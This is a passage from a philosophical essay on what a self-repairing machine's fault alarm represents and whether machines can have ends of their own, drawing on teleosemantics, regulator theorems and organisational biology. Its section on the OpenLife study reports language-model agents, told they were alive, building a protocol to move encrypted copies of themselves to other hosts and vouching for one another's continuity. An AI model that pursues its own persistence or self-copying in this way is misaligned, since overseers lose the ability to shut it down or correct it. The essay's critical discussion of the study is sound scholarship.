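| Cause of the alarm | "Bearing worn" | "Bearing above 65 degrees" | "Reading above 65 degrees" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear heats the bearing to 70 | True | True | True |
| Sunlight heats a sound bearing to 70 | False | True | True |
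| Thermometer sticks at 70 on a sound bearing at 50 | False | False | True |
| Thermometer sticks at 70 on a worn bearing at 60 | True | False | True |

On Millikan's view, the sunlit bearing and the stuck thermometer on a sound bearing both produce misrepresentations. In the last row the alarm is true, but only by luck, because the detector is broken. Papineau describes the reverse kind of luck, in which a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water, but its belief about the stream is false.

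A missed fault is harder to classify. If a cold draught keeps a worn bearing at 60 degrees, the detector stays silent and fails at its job. But silence may not be a signal, in which case the detector has malfunctioned without misrepresenting anything. If the detector instead sends an "all clear" every second, and the module keeps the pump at full speed because of it, the "all clear" is a signal and it is false.

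Frequent false alarms do not change what an alarm means. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. The call still means "eagle", because looking up helps only when there is an eagle. Similarly, an alarm still means "bearing worn" when engineers set the threshold so low that most alarms are false. They have good reason to do this if a needless bearing change wastes one hour and a seizure wastes a thousand.

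### Versions that start from information

Informational versions of teleosemantics emphasize the producer more. The philosopher Fred Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of *indicating*. A state indicates a condition only if that condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, given particular background conditions. An alarm with a very low threshold does not indicate wear in this sense unless shade and a working thermometer count as background conditions. Millikan's account requires only that alarms and wear have occurred together often enough for the consumer to benefit, so it does not need to specify such conditions separately.

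Karen Neander held that a sensory state represents the cause that the system has the function of responding to. The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. For Millikan, the state that triggers the tongue means "frog food", because only food makes the flick worthwhile. Neander objected that an object's nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eyes, so the state can only mean that something small, dark and moving is present.

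The two accounts agree about the worn bearing because wear, unlike nutritional value, affects the sensor. It causes heat, and the detector responds to heat as a means of responding to wear. Under Neander's rule, a system that responds to a nearer cause as a means of responding to a more distant one represents the more distant one.

Millikan's and Neander's accounts would differ on what the alarm means if the engineers replaced the thermometer with a counter that raised the alarm after 10,000 hours of running. Wear has no effect on the counter. For Millikan, the alarm would still mean "bearing worn", and it would be false if the bearing were sound. If we extend Neander's account from perception to machines, the alarm would mean that the pump had run for 10,000 hours, and it would be true.

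In Nicholas Shea's 2018 account, content can come from several sources. A representational system must produce some outcome *robustly*, in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also responds to light just barely does. The pump arguably qualifies because its detector combines temperature with speed, but a simple cut-out that trips at 65 degrees probably would not. The system's internal parts must also either carry information about relevant features of the world or share the structure of those features.

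Finally, something must have stabilised the outcome. Natural selection and learning can do this, and so can the outcome's past contribution to the system's survival. Shea also accepts design, so his view agrees with Millikan's about the pump as designed. But on Shea's view, even an accidental double of the pump could come to represent wear once a bearing change had saved it from destruction.

When what an alarm means depends on several sources, those sources can conflict. Suppose the pump adjusts its own threshold and keeps the settings that lead to the fewest breakdowns. In a very hot factory, most of the benefit might come from resting bearings that are overheated but not worn. The pump's design would then support the meaning "worn", while its learning would support "overheated". An alarm about a hot, unworn bearing would be false according to the design but true according to the learning.

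### Worn, hot or above the threshold

Dretske used certain ocean bacteria to show how hard it can be to settle what a detector represents. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into low-oxygen mud, where they can survive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets may be misrepresenting where the safe mud is, or correctly representing the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions fit the magnets' function, since the bacteria find the mud by following the field.

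The alarm has the same problem, because the detector finds wear by way of heat, and heat by way of a reading. The available repair actions narrow down the answer:

- If the module moves the shaft to a spare bearing, the action helps only when the main bearing is worn, so the alarm means "bearing worn".
- If the module slows the pump until the bearing cools, the action helps whether friction or sunlight caused the heat, so the alarm means "bearing too hot".
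- If the module only counts alarms so that engineers can adjust the threshold, the count is correct whenever the reading was too high, so the alarm means "reading above threshold".
- If the module replaces a unit containing both the bearing and the thermometer, the alarm means that one of them is faulty. A stuck thermometer on a sound bearing then causes a true alarm.

With this method, the alarm's meaning can be only as specific as the repair it triggers. If the repair module replaces worn and cracked bearings in the same way, the alarm means only that the bearing needs replacing. If one alarm goes to several modules, it may have a different meaning for each.

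Neander objected that a consumer-based method can also make meanings too specific. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, so its signal might have to mean "food that is not infected". Moving the shaft likewise helps only if the spare bearing is sound, so the alarm might have to mean "main bearing worn and spare bearing sound". Millikan replied that a signal can have such a specific meaning only if its producer is sensitive to information about the extra condition. The pump's detector has no sensor on the spare, so the spare's condition is not part of the alarm's meaning. The reply is plausible, but it makes meaning depend on the producer as well as the consumer.

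### Whether a set point represents a goal

Millikan calls a signal *directive* if it represents what its consumer is to bring about, and *descriptive* if it represents how things are. A signal that does both at once is a *pushmi-pullyu* representation. The pump's alarm is one, because it both represents the bearing as worn and makes the module move the shaft. No other part of the pump represents what to do about wear.

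A thermostat's set point is a good candidate for a directive representation. Each position of the dial corresponds to a different room temperature, and the circuit's function is to produce that temperature. Like the dial, the fuse is a cause of the heating, but none of its states corresponds to a temperature the heater is supposed to reach. Watt's governor seems to lack a directive representation. The weight of its arms helps determine the engine's speed, but no part compares the actual speed with a separate setting.

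*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025) identifies goals with *attractors*, the states towards which a self-maintaining system tends, and rejects the view that they are encoded contents. This works well for a governor, but not for a thermostat whose heater is too weak to reach the set point, because the room tends towards a lower temperature. If the set point is instead a directive representation, it is still the goal, but an unfulfilled one.

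A thermostat doesn't have a goal of its own just because it represents one. A shopping list represents what someone is to buy, but buying those things isn't the list's goal.

### Whether regulation requires a model

The pump's detector uses a model because its engineers included one. Some theorems seem to show that every successful regulator must have a model, which would make representation unavoidable in self-repairing machines. The best known is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

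Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome, which S and R together determine. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and rises as outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if it makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state: R = h(S).

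To prove it, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state with r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes with r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Using the response with the more likely outcome more often would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and lower the entropy, so the regulator would not have been optimal. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest regulator uses only one of them.

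The theorem proves much less than the title claims. Suppose that a module always moves the shaft to the spare bearing, whatever the condition of the main one. As long as the spare is sound, the pump always runs, so the entropy is zero. The response is also a constant function of the main bearing's state, so the module qualifies as a model of that bearing under the theorem, even though it cannot distinguish a worn bearing from a new one. A module that always cut the power would also produce zero entropy, since the pump would never run.

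Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but call those regulators unnecessarily complex. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. The post proves a stronger result under four conditions:

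- The regulator must make optimal decisions.
- It must store early information until later information arrives.
- It must store as little as possible.
- The later information can pose so many different problems that any difference in what the regulator should believe about the system would matter to at least one of them.

The information it stores must then be equivalent to the probabilities it should assign to the system's possible states. A pump controller might meet these conditions if it recorded temperatures all day and received the list of the pump's next jobs only at night. The bearing alarm does not meet them, because it always leads to the same action.

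### A controller that copies its disturbance

Control theory has a more exact result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems and published in the 1970s. If a controller removes the error completely, and still does so when the system's parameters change slightly, it must use feedback and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and reference signals. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives the example of the *integrator*, a common component of industrial controllers.

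The heated room shows how an integrator works. Its proportional controller let the temperature fall to 19.5 degrees when it was 5 degrees outside. Now add a term I to the heater's power:

P = 1,000 + 900 (20 − T) + I, with dI/dt = k (20 − T),

where k is a positive constant. I keeps growing as long as the room is too cold, so the system can settle only when T is exactly 20. At 5 degrees outside, the room then loses 1,500 watts, and I must be 500. In general,

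I = 100 (10 − Tₒ),

so an engineer could work out the outside temperature from I, although the controller has no sensor outside.

When the error is zero, I stays constant, as the outside temperature does. In this sense, the integrator copies the disturbance's dynamics. If the outside temperature fell by 1 degree every hour, I would have to grow by 100 watts every hour. I can grow only while there is an error, so an error of 100/k degrees would remain. The controller would need a second integrator, which copies steady change, to remove that error.

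But I does not represent the outside temperature just because the two match. If someone leaves a window open, the room loses more heat and I rises, although the weather is the same. For the heater to work properly, I must match the extra heat loss, whatever causes it. On a consumer-based view, I therefore represents the extra heat required, and the open window does not make it false.

Conant and Ashby regarded control by error as inferior to feedforward control because control by error always leaves some variation. This is compatible with the internal model principle, which concerns long-run error under disturbances that follow a known pattern. The integrator, for example, still lets the room cool at first.

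Wonham has also stated the principle in a general form that covers nonlinear systems, but it needs strong assumptions. One of them, as the Alignment Forum post *The Internal Model Principle* points out, is that the controller runs entirely by itself while the system is in a desired state. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, show that an observer can interpret such a controller as having expectations about its environment. These expectations change over time to keep pace with the environment, but observations never alter them. In this respect the internal model differs from a fault detector, which relies on observations to find out about a fault.

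A newer theorem covers every good regulator, but makes the model depend partly on an observer. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, consider the combined states of a regulator and its environment. The regulator is good if there is a set G of acceptable combined states, and within it a non-empty set K that the system never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then attribute a belief to each internal state x of the regulator, namely that the environment is in one of the states

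ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in K}.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives information. Their example of a trivial case is a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one unchanging belief. A detective who eliminates suspects is at the other extreme. The bearing detector is closer to the doorstop but is not trivial, because its state depends on what happens to the bearing.

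*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* cites the 1970 theorem as showing that every effective regulator must embody a model. That claim is true only if "model" is broad enough to include the doorstop's unchanging belief or the module that always changes the bearing. Successful self-repair is therefore weak evidence of representation unless the machine's internal states also vary with the fault and guide the repair.

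### Trained networks and meaning without history

Researchers have to find the signals inside a trained network before they can ask what those signals mean. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This shows that the activity carries information about the board, but not that the network uses that information. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the activity and checking whether the network's moves change as expected.

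The same tests could show whether the 68-kilogram walking robot's network carries and uses information about a dead joint. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like evolution to meet teleosemantics' requirement of selection. If they are right, the training history that may give the network's units their functions could also make their activity represent the dead joint.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based account to an algorithm that turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Mallory argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this analysis, the embedding of "bearing" describes how people use the word, not bearings themselves. This illustrates how the task that shaped a signal can limit its meaning, even when people find the signal useful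 for other purposes.

Some philosophers want to explain representation without appealing to a history of selection, partly so that a duplicate created by accident can have representations. Timothy Schroeder holds that feedback regulation itself gives things functions. On his account, a state represents wear if the system regulates it to correspond to wear, which requires a disposition to change the state whenever the two fail to match. This account would suit self-repairing machines, since nobody would need to know who built them or how training shaped them to say what their states represent.

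Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, objects that such dispositions depend on the rest of the system. Suppose the thermometer's wire breaks and the alarm stays on. If the machine's actual condition determines its dispositions, it is no longer disposed to correct the alarm. The alarm then represents nothing, so it cannot be false, although broken sensors are a common cause of false alarms. Schroeder could answer that the machine would correct the alarm under standard conditions, with the wire intact. But Hundertmark argues that standard conditions are those in which everything works as designed, which makes representation depend on the machine's history after all.

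One reply is to compare the pump with others of its type, as in Gualtiero Piccinini's theory. Hundertmark considers this the most promising reply but doubts that it helps with accidental doubles. It would not help with one-off machines either.

### Representing oneself

The explanation of what the alarm means did not depend on the bearing being part of the pump. If engineers attached the thermometer to a neighbouring pump and connected the alarm to a module that repaired that pump, the alarm would mean "bearing worn" for the same reasons. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues applies both to systems that regulate their surroundings and to systems that regulate themselves, and in both cases it attributes to the system a model of the environment.

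A representation is about the machine itself because of how the machine uses it. The four-legged robot from Cornell University modelled a body with one short leg. The model needed no label marking that body as the robot's own, because the robot used the model only to control its own motors. Similarly, a beaver's warning splash needs no separate sign for "here".

A practical weakness of self-diagnosis is that one fault can disable both a part and its detector. If the pump loses power, a detector on the same supply stops reporting, while one on the neighbouring pump can still report the failure. Engineers often deal with this by having a unit send a regular pulse, so that a missing pulse signals that something is wrong.

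A more important difference is whether a machine can detect its own false alarms. After the pump's module moves the shaft, the main bearing is idle and should cool. If the reading stays at 70 degrees, friction was not the cause, and a suitable program could withdraw the diagnosis and test the thermometer. According to Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, for a system to represent in the full sense, its own organisation must register a misrepresentation as a failure. It is not enough for an observer to notice the mismatch. Wu doubts that teleosemantics can explain how any system first acquires such states, because the theory assumes a system already organised to use them. Engineers supplied that organisation in the pump.

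A pump that can withdraw its false alarms comes closer to Wu's standard than one that can only raise alarms. It comes equally close whether the alarms are about its own faults or another pump's.

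## Whether a machine can have ends of its own by maintaining itself

A pump that withdraws its false alarms still loses nothing when it is wrong. If it misses a fault and the bearing seizes, production stops and the factory's owner loses money, but the pump continues to exist. Many philosophers think a living thing is different because its existence depends on what it does. They look for the source of its purposes in this dependence rather than in selection or design.

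### From Kant's watch to the living cell

Immanuel Kant gave the idea its classic form in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He argued that the parts of an "organised being" produce and maintain one another. A tree grows leaves, for example, and the leaves keep the tree alive. In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not produce it. Kant added that a watch does not replace its missing parts or repair itself. A self-repairing machine therefore has at least one ability that he thought set organisms apart.

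Kant could not see how mechanical causes would produce the mutual dependence found in organisms, and he left people to reason as if purposes in nature were real, without concluding that they are (García-Valdecasas, 2021, *On the naturalisation of teleology*). *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes today's organisational approach as a distinctive attempt to go further and explain purpose as a natural phenomenon.

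The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas added the notion of need. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued against cybernetics that a feedback device exists whether or not it is running, while an organism has to stay active to exist. It constantly uses up matter and has to find more outside itself. For Jonas, this need gives even the simplest organism a concern for its own continuation.

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the same circular organisation without referring to need. They called a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if its processes keep producing the components that carry out those processes. Their model was the single cell. At first they insisted that such systems are purposeless and that purposes belong only to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind. He and Andreas Weber attributed an intrinsic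 purpose to living things in an article published in 2002, after Varela's death.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a theorist of the *enactive* approach, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies, thought that self-production alone was too crude a standard. A cell either continues to produce itself or does not, so by this standard no surviving state is better than another. He therefore added *adaptivity*, a system's ability to register that it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and to move away from that limit. A bacterium is adaptive, for example, if it swims towards sugar when its supplies run low.

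A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery falls to 15 per cent also responds to an approaching limit. If the battery runs out, however, the robot only stops until someone charges it.

### Closure of constraints

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich have given the most exact account of the circle. Their basic notion is a *constraint*, a structure that channels a process without being used up. A pipe constrains the flow of water, and an enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a chemical reaction and is still there afterwards.

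Organisational closure exists when constraints depend on one another for their production or maintenance. In a very simplified cell, two constraints form a circle:

**membrane** → holds in the materials for making → **enzymes** → speed up the reactions that build → **membrane**

The arrangement in a pump is a chain:

**factory** → makes → **bearing** → lets the shaft turn → water reaches the customer

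The turning shaft does not help make a bearing. The cell's constraints form a closed circle only in the sense that each depends on the other. The cell still has to take in food and energy from outside.

Moreno and Mossio use closure to explain both purposes and functions. A cell still exists partly because its activity maintains the conditions for its existence. García-Valdecasas quotes Mossio and Bich's slogan for this idea, "biological systems are what they do". A part's function is its contribution to this self-maintenance. The heart has the function of pumping because the lungs, liver and other organs depend on its pumping, and the heart depends on them. On this account, a part can fail at its function even without a history of selection, so an accidental double of an animal would have a heart with a function as soon as it was alive.

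Some ordinary machines contain parts that depend on each other. A laptop's processor controls the fan, and the fan keeps the processor from burning out. But the heat comes from the processor's own activity, so shutting the laptop down removes the danger. The laptop can then sit in a drawer for years with neither part depending on the other, whereas a cell dies if its activity stops.

### A cell, a flame and a parked robot

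A cell would cease to exist if its own activity stopped, a condition called *precariousness*. Its membrane leaks and its proteins break down, so it must work constantly to replace what it loses.

A candle flame is precarious too. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so the flame exists only while it burns. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, quoted by McGilchrist in *ch 12 extract 3*, said a flame resembles an animal because nobody can stop it, examine its parts and start it again. By contrast, someone can switch off a parked robot, take out a motor, put it back and switch the robot on again.

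Nicholson (2018), in *Reconceptualizing the Organism*, uses thermodynamics to explain how machines differ from organisms. A machine has *static* stability, since its structure is at or near equilibrium and needs no energy to persist. An organism has *dynamic* stability, which it maintains only by taking in energy and matter and giving off waste. A running engine also burns fuel and gives off exhaust, but Nicholson replies that comparing fuel with food underestimates metabolism, because food becomes part of the animal, while fuel passes through an engine block that stays the same piece of metal.

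The contrast is less absolute than it sounds. Suppose that a cell's working structure, M, breaks down at 5 per cent an hour and that the cell's activity rebuilds it at a rate r:

dM/dt = r − 0.05M.

The structure is steady when M = 20r. If the activity stops, r is zero and M halves about every 14 hours. The same equation applies to a parked robot, but the robot decays much more slowly. If it corrodes at 1 per cent a year, half of it is left after 69 years.

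Cooling can also make a cell decay very slowly. Clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years, with practically no activity in them, and some later develop into healthy children. McGilchrist writes that an organism would die if its flow of matter and energy stopped even for an instant, which is too strong. A cell is precarious at the temperatures at which it lives, and how precarious anything is depends on how fast it decays in its surroundings.

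### The argument about own ends

Nicholson makes two separate points about machines, that they serve other people's ends and that they exist independently of their activity. Together with the organisational account of purpose, they suggest the following argument:

1. An end is a system's own only if the system's continued existence depends on its activity serving that end.
2. A machine continues to exist whether or not its activity serves any end.
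3. Therefore, a machine's ends are not its own.

This argument does not depend on where the machine came from, unlike the argument that purposes stay with the maker. A copy of the six-legged robot that came about by accident would, like the original, lack ends of its own because it too can lie idle in a cupboard. The argument also does not depend on how well the machine corrects errors. Nicholson quotes Peter McLaughlin's comparison of an elephant's heart, which pumps for the good of the elephant, with the pump in an air conditioner, which circulates fluid for the good of whoever owns or sells the machine.

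### Machines that depend on their own activity

The premise that machines continue to exist without doing anything is true of laptops and parked robots, but not of every machine. The European Space Agency's GOCE satellite, launched in 2009 to map the Earth's gravity, orbited at about 255 kilometres, low enough for the thin air to drag it down. It lasted as long as it did only because its instruments kept measuring the drag and its ion engine kept cancelling it. When the engine ran out of propellant in October 2013, the satellite sank, and three weeks later it broke up in the atmosphere.

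GOCE even had a circle of constraints, in which the solar panels powered the engine, the engine kept the satellite in orbit, and being in orbit kept the panels and engine from burning up. A defender of the organisational account could reply that the satellite never made or renewed any of its parts and only protected finished ones from an outside danger, as a person does by holding an umbrella over a radio. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument from the premise that machines exist whether or not they perform to the claim that they don't produce their own parts.

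Other machines might produce their own parts without being precarious. If the proposed teams of modular robots, which would replace one another's faulty modules, also mined ore and manufactured the modules, their parts would produce one another, as Kant required. No outside agent would have to decide when a part needed replacing, so Nicholson's point about repair would no longer apply. But if a whole team shut down for a year, someone could probably clean it and restart it. Over a century, corrosion would destroy an idle team, while a working one could last. Whether such a team satisfies the premise therefore depends on the length of time considered.

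Self-reproduction doesn't help much in giving a machine ends of its own. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed an automaton that could build a copy of itself. It had a constructor that could build any machine from a coded description, a copier that duplicated descriptions, and a controller. The controller made the constructor build a new machine from a description of all three parts, then made the copier duplicate that description for the new machine. Because the copier duplicated the description without interpreting it, the description did not have to contain a description of itself, which would have led to an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions.

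The detailed version of von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton did not maintain itself. It existed on an unlimited grid of squares, each of which could be in one of 29 states. If the automaton stopped halfway through copying itself, its squares would stay as they were, and a finished copy did nothing to keep the original in existence.

In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) distinguishes self-replicating robots, which assemble copies of themselves from parts that people supply, from self-producing systems, which continually make their own parts. According to Sims, no robot could yet make its materials from the ground up.

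### A simulated robot with swapped sensors

Di Paolo tried to bring machines closer to organisms by linking a robot's behaviour to its internal stability. In an experiment published in 2000, he used an evolutionary algorithm to produce neural networks for a simulated robot with two wheels and two light sensors. The algorithm selected networks that moved the robot towards lights and kept the activity of their neurons within set limits. If a neuron's activity went outside its limits, its connections changed until the activity was back in range.

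Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. At first, the robot moved away from lights. This disturbed the activity of its neurons, which set off changes in the connections, and after a long period of adjustment the robot approached lights again. The algorithm had never tested the networks with swapped sensors. Di Paolo (2010) extended these models in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*.

The design resembles Ashby's homeostat, which also changed its settings until certain quantities were back in range. But the newer design also connects those quantities to a useful behaviour. Without that connection, the simulated robot could have stabilised its neurons by ignoring the lights. The homeostat would stop at any stable setting, whereas the robot usually became stable by doing what it had done before.

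But the algorithm made this link by rewarding light-following and stable neurons together. An animal that stops finding food becomes weaker, whether or not anyone has arranged a reward. When the robot's neurons left their limits, the connections between them changed, but the network remained in the computer's memory and the robot kept driving around. The robot's existence did not depend on keeping its neurons within those limits.

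### Flames, chemical cycles and the question of benefit

The premise about ends is that a thing can have ends of its own only if its existence depends on its activity. A flame meets this condition but does not refute the premise, because the premise does not make the condition sufficient. The flame is a problem for anyone who argues that organisms have ends because their existence depends on their activity, since the same argument would apply to the flame. Moreno and Mossio answer that a flame supports itself through a single process, whereas an organism has many constraints that maintain one another, none of which could maintain itself alone.

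García-Valdecasas doubts that this is enough. In an *autocatalytic* cycle, molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. Each kind of molecule depends on the others, but the cycle doesn't seem to run for anyone's good. It makes new A molecules rather than preserving the old ones, and "the set" of molecules is only an abstraction. The cycle also tends to use up its raw materials, as a flame consumes its candle. García-Valdecasas concludes that closure describes how a system keeps going but not who benefits, and that organisational accounts assume a beneficiary without arguing for one.

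García-Valdecasas prefers a theory called *teleodynamics*, whose main model is anthropologist Terrence Deacon's *autogen*. In this hypothetical system, an autocatalytic cycle also produces molecules that assemble into a shell. The shell encloses the catalysts and stops the reaction before it uses up the materials around it. If something breaks the shell, the catalysts spill out, the reaction restarts and a new shell forms.

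The autogen is a self-repairing system that is at rest while intact. It needs no energy until something damages it, and then it repairs itself and becomes inactive again. This makes it poor support for the argument that machines lack ends because they can be at rest. If an autogen can have an end of its own, having one does not require continuous activity, so a repair robot that lies idle until damage occurs cannot lack ends merely because it is idle.

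In *Biological agency* (2025), the biologists James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne criticise the view that all organisms, including those without nervous systems, have a capacity for self-determining, goal-directed activity that ordinary mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain. They find no evidence that this view has advanced experimental research, and argue that feedback mechanisms that operate on several scales and evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better.

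If they are right, a bacterium's regulation differs from a machine's in complexity and history, and biologists do not need a special kind of purpose to explain it. The objection is weaker against closure itself. Whether enzymes and membranes maintain each other is a factual question, and Mossio and Bich can present closure as one more thing that mechanisms do. It is harder for them to justify calling the result an *end*. DiFrisco and Gawne see no scientific use for the word, and García-Valdecasas thinks an end requires a beneficiary. On either view, closure alone does not establish that an organism has ends.

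### Ends that do not serve survival

The premise that a system's own ends are those that contribute to its continued existence is hard to apply even to some organisms whose purposes few people doubt. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies around the time they hatch. Guarding them contributes nothing to her continued existence, so by the premise it is not an end of her own. Some organisational theorists reply that parents and offspring are stages of one longer-lived system that maintains itself by reproducing. This explains why guarding the eggs has a function, but it makes survival an end of the lineage rather than of the octopus.

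People also have goals unrelated to survival, such as finishing a crossword. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama deal with such goals by extending self-maintenance from the body to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that make the next repetition more likely. They compare an isolated habit to a parasite. But a web of habits that depend on one another forms an identity with its own conditions for continuing, and an action can be good or bad for that identity even if it doesn't affect the body's survival.

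On this account, a goal is a constraint on movement and perception that lasts until the agent reaches or abandons it. Each goal is a means to a broader one, and the broadest is maintaining the whole web. In one example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass, looks in the refrigerator and the pantry, tries a shop, and finds the drink in a café. When the guest doesn't find it in the refrigerator, that search ends, but the larger goal remains and directs the next search. Besides quenching thirst, the drink makes the guest feel at ease with other people.

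Barandiaran and Rama require goal-directed behaviour to meet conditions at its beginning, middle and end. At the beginning, something about the goal must start to shape the behaviour. While the behaviour is under way, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or change its strategy. At the end, the agent must move on to something else if it has succeeded, or else adjust, try another method or give up the goal in a way that makes sense given its other goals. Repeating the same behaviour regardless of the result, like a broken washing machine that keeps running the same programme, is not goal-directed.

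When the camera would not switch off, the Remote Agent replaced the failing command with a new plan that served the same broader goals, which fits most of this pattern. Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that the goals were its own, because the failure put no identity at risk. In their view, failing to meet designers' goals typically has no consequences for a machine. Recording a state as "failed" is not a consequence in their sense if nothing else changes.

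Their reply preserves the idea that ends depend on self-maintenance, but it weakens the case against machines. If a web of habits can have its own ends, only the pattern of behaviour has to be precarious, however durable the robot's metal body is. A robot could meet this condition if its controller's connections faded without use, so that each of its ways of acting survived only through repetition. A network with fixed settings, such as one that no longer changes after training, would not qualify. Barandiaran and Rama describe habits as depending on and contributing to a living body, so they could insist that a metabolism is also necessary, but then doing a crossword would again need some connection with survival.

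### Language-model agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers in Japan, describes six language-model agents that ran with internet access for about twelve weeks, until mid-June. Two used versions of Claude, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a local model. Nobody assigned them tasks. Each call to a model reduced the agent's budget, and the researchers treated an empty budget as death.

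A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the system stored each agent's memories and self-description in files and loaded them whenever the agent woke. The agent could rewrite those files, which shaped its next session. Early in the experiment, the system woke an agent every five minutes, and the agent used most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent took the name sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to the next self to wake. Later, the agents could set the interval themselves.

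One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and each agent had a website. The agents also made mistakes with strangers. One called liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. Afterwards the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact. They also developed a scheme in which agents vouch for one another's continuity, and a protocol for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere after the others agree that its host machine has failed.

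The agents earned almost nothing. The experiment began with a balance of 600 dollars, and no agent earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers provided an allowance of 15 dollars a day. The only income Masumori and colleagues report came from sami, which published a book of its essays on about day 79 and sold one copy on day 85 for five dollars, a third of one day's allowance.

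People did much of the maintenance. They created accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested, partly because websites require phone numbers and other proof that a user is human. A seventh agent changed code and settings under human supervision. The researchers also rebuilt parts of the system while it was running, so later agents had abilities that earlier ones lacked.

The researchers also changed the agent's instructions. The software OpenLife runs on came with a rule that the agent should not pursue self-preservation and should behave as a personal assistant. In late April they removed this rule and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". Messages not prompted by a recent one then became much more common. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate spontaneous development from the effect of the new description. If an agent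 talks about survival after people have told it that it is alive, that is little evidence that it has a concern of its own.

The budget had some basis in reality, because running a model costs money. But the researchers made the rule that an agent dies when its budget reaches zero, and when all the agents were failing, they changed the terms and kept the agents running. Someone can feed a starving animal, but no one can save it by changing the rules.

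A hospital patient on dialysis depends on equipment, staff and payments, yet no one concludes that the patient's life matters only to the hospital, so dependence on other people is not the main problem. But the patient's body begins to fail within days if the supplies stop. If an OpenLife agent's money runs out, its files remain on a disk and the model remains available, so a payment a year later could restart it from the same files. The agent's files and sessions do form a circle, because the files shape the sessions and the sessions rewrite the files. But the files would last without being rewritten, just as the laptop's parts would last in the drawer.

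The stake was therefore mostly a rule imposed on the agents. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that can solve a problem it is given is much worse at finding and solving problems whose solutions would help it persist. They do not claim to have created life or organisational closure. Whether an agent would protect its operation as a means to another goal is a separate question, because that would not require survival to be an end in itself.

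### Machines built to be vulnerable

If a rule cannot give a machine a stake in what happens to it, a different kind of body might. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that are made of soft, easily damaged materials and regulate their own condition. In a passage that Sims quotes, they ask whether an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders to the point of endangering itself. Sims gives the example of a robot that recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid a bite.

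Sims calls the missing property *self-concern*, the tendency of a system to bring about states that allow it to go on maintaining itself. It need not involve conscious feeling. Sims argues that it requires at least three things, though all three together may not be enough. The system must control an exchange of energy and matter with its surroundings and use it to produce and maintain itself. Its surface must carry information about both its surroundings and its own condition. Its parts must also share the fate of the whole, as cells do when they depend on the body they help keep alive.

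Soft materials are useful for the second of these. The way a soft skin deforms under pressure gives information about the object pressing on it, and slow or irregular recovery afterwards can mean that the skin is damaged. Researchers have put strain sensors into self-healing materials so that a robot's controller can detect damage, which the plastic with the capsules could not do. Soft bodies also suffer damage quickly enough for a change of behaviour to prevent more of it, whereas steel may corrode for decades before it fails.

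A thing can be easy to damage without having a stake in what happens to it. A wine glass is fragile, but it does not have the end of staying whole. With sensors and a program that avoids pressure, the glass would regulate its condition, but engineers could just as easily write a program that seeks pressure. Sims's requirement of self-production is meant to supply the missing stake. Only a system that wears out needs to produce itself, and if it rebuilds itself from what it collects, it would depend on collecting it. A program that made such a system seek pressure would destroy the system it runs on.

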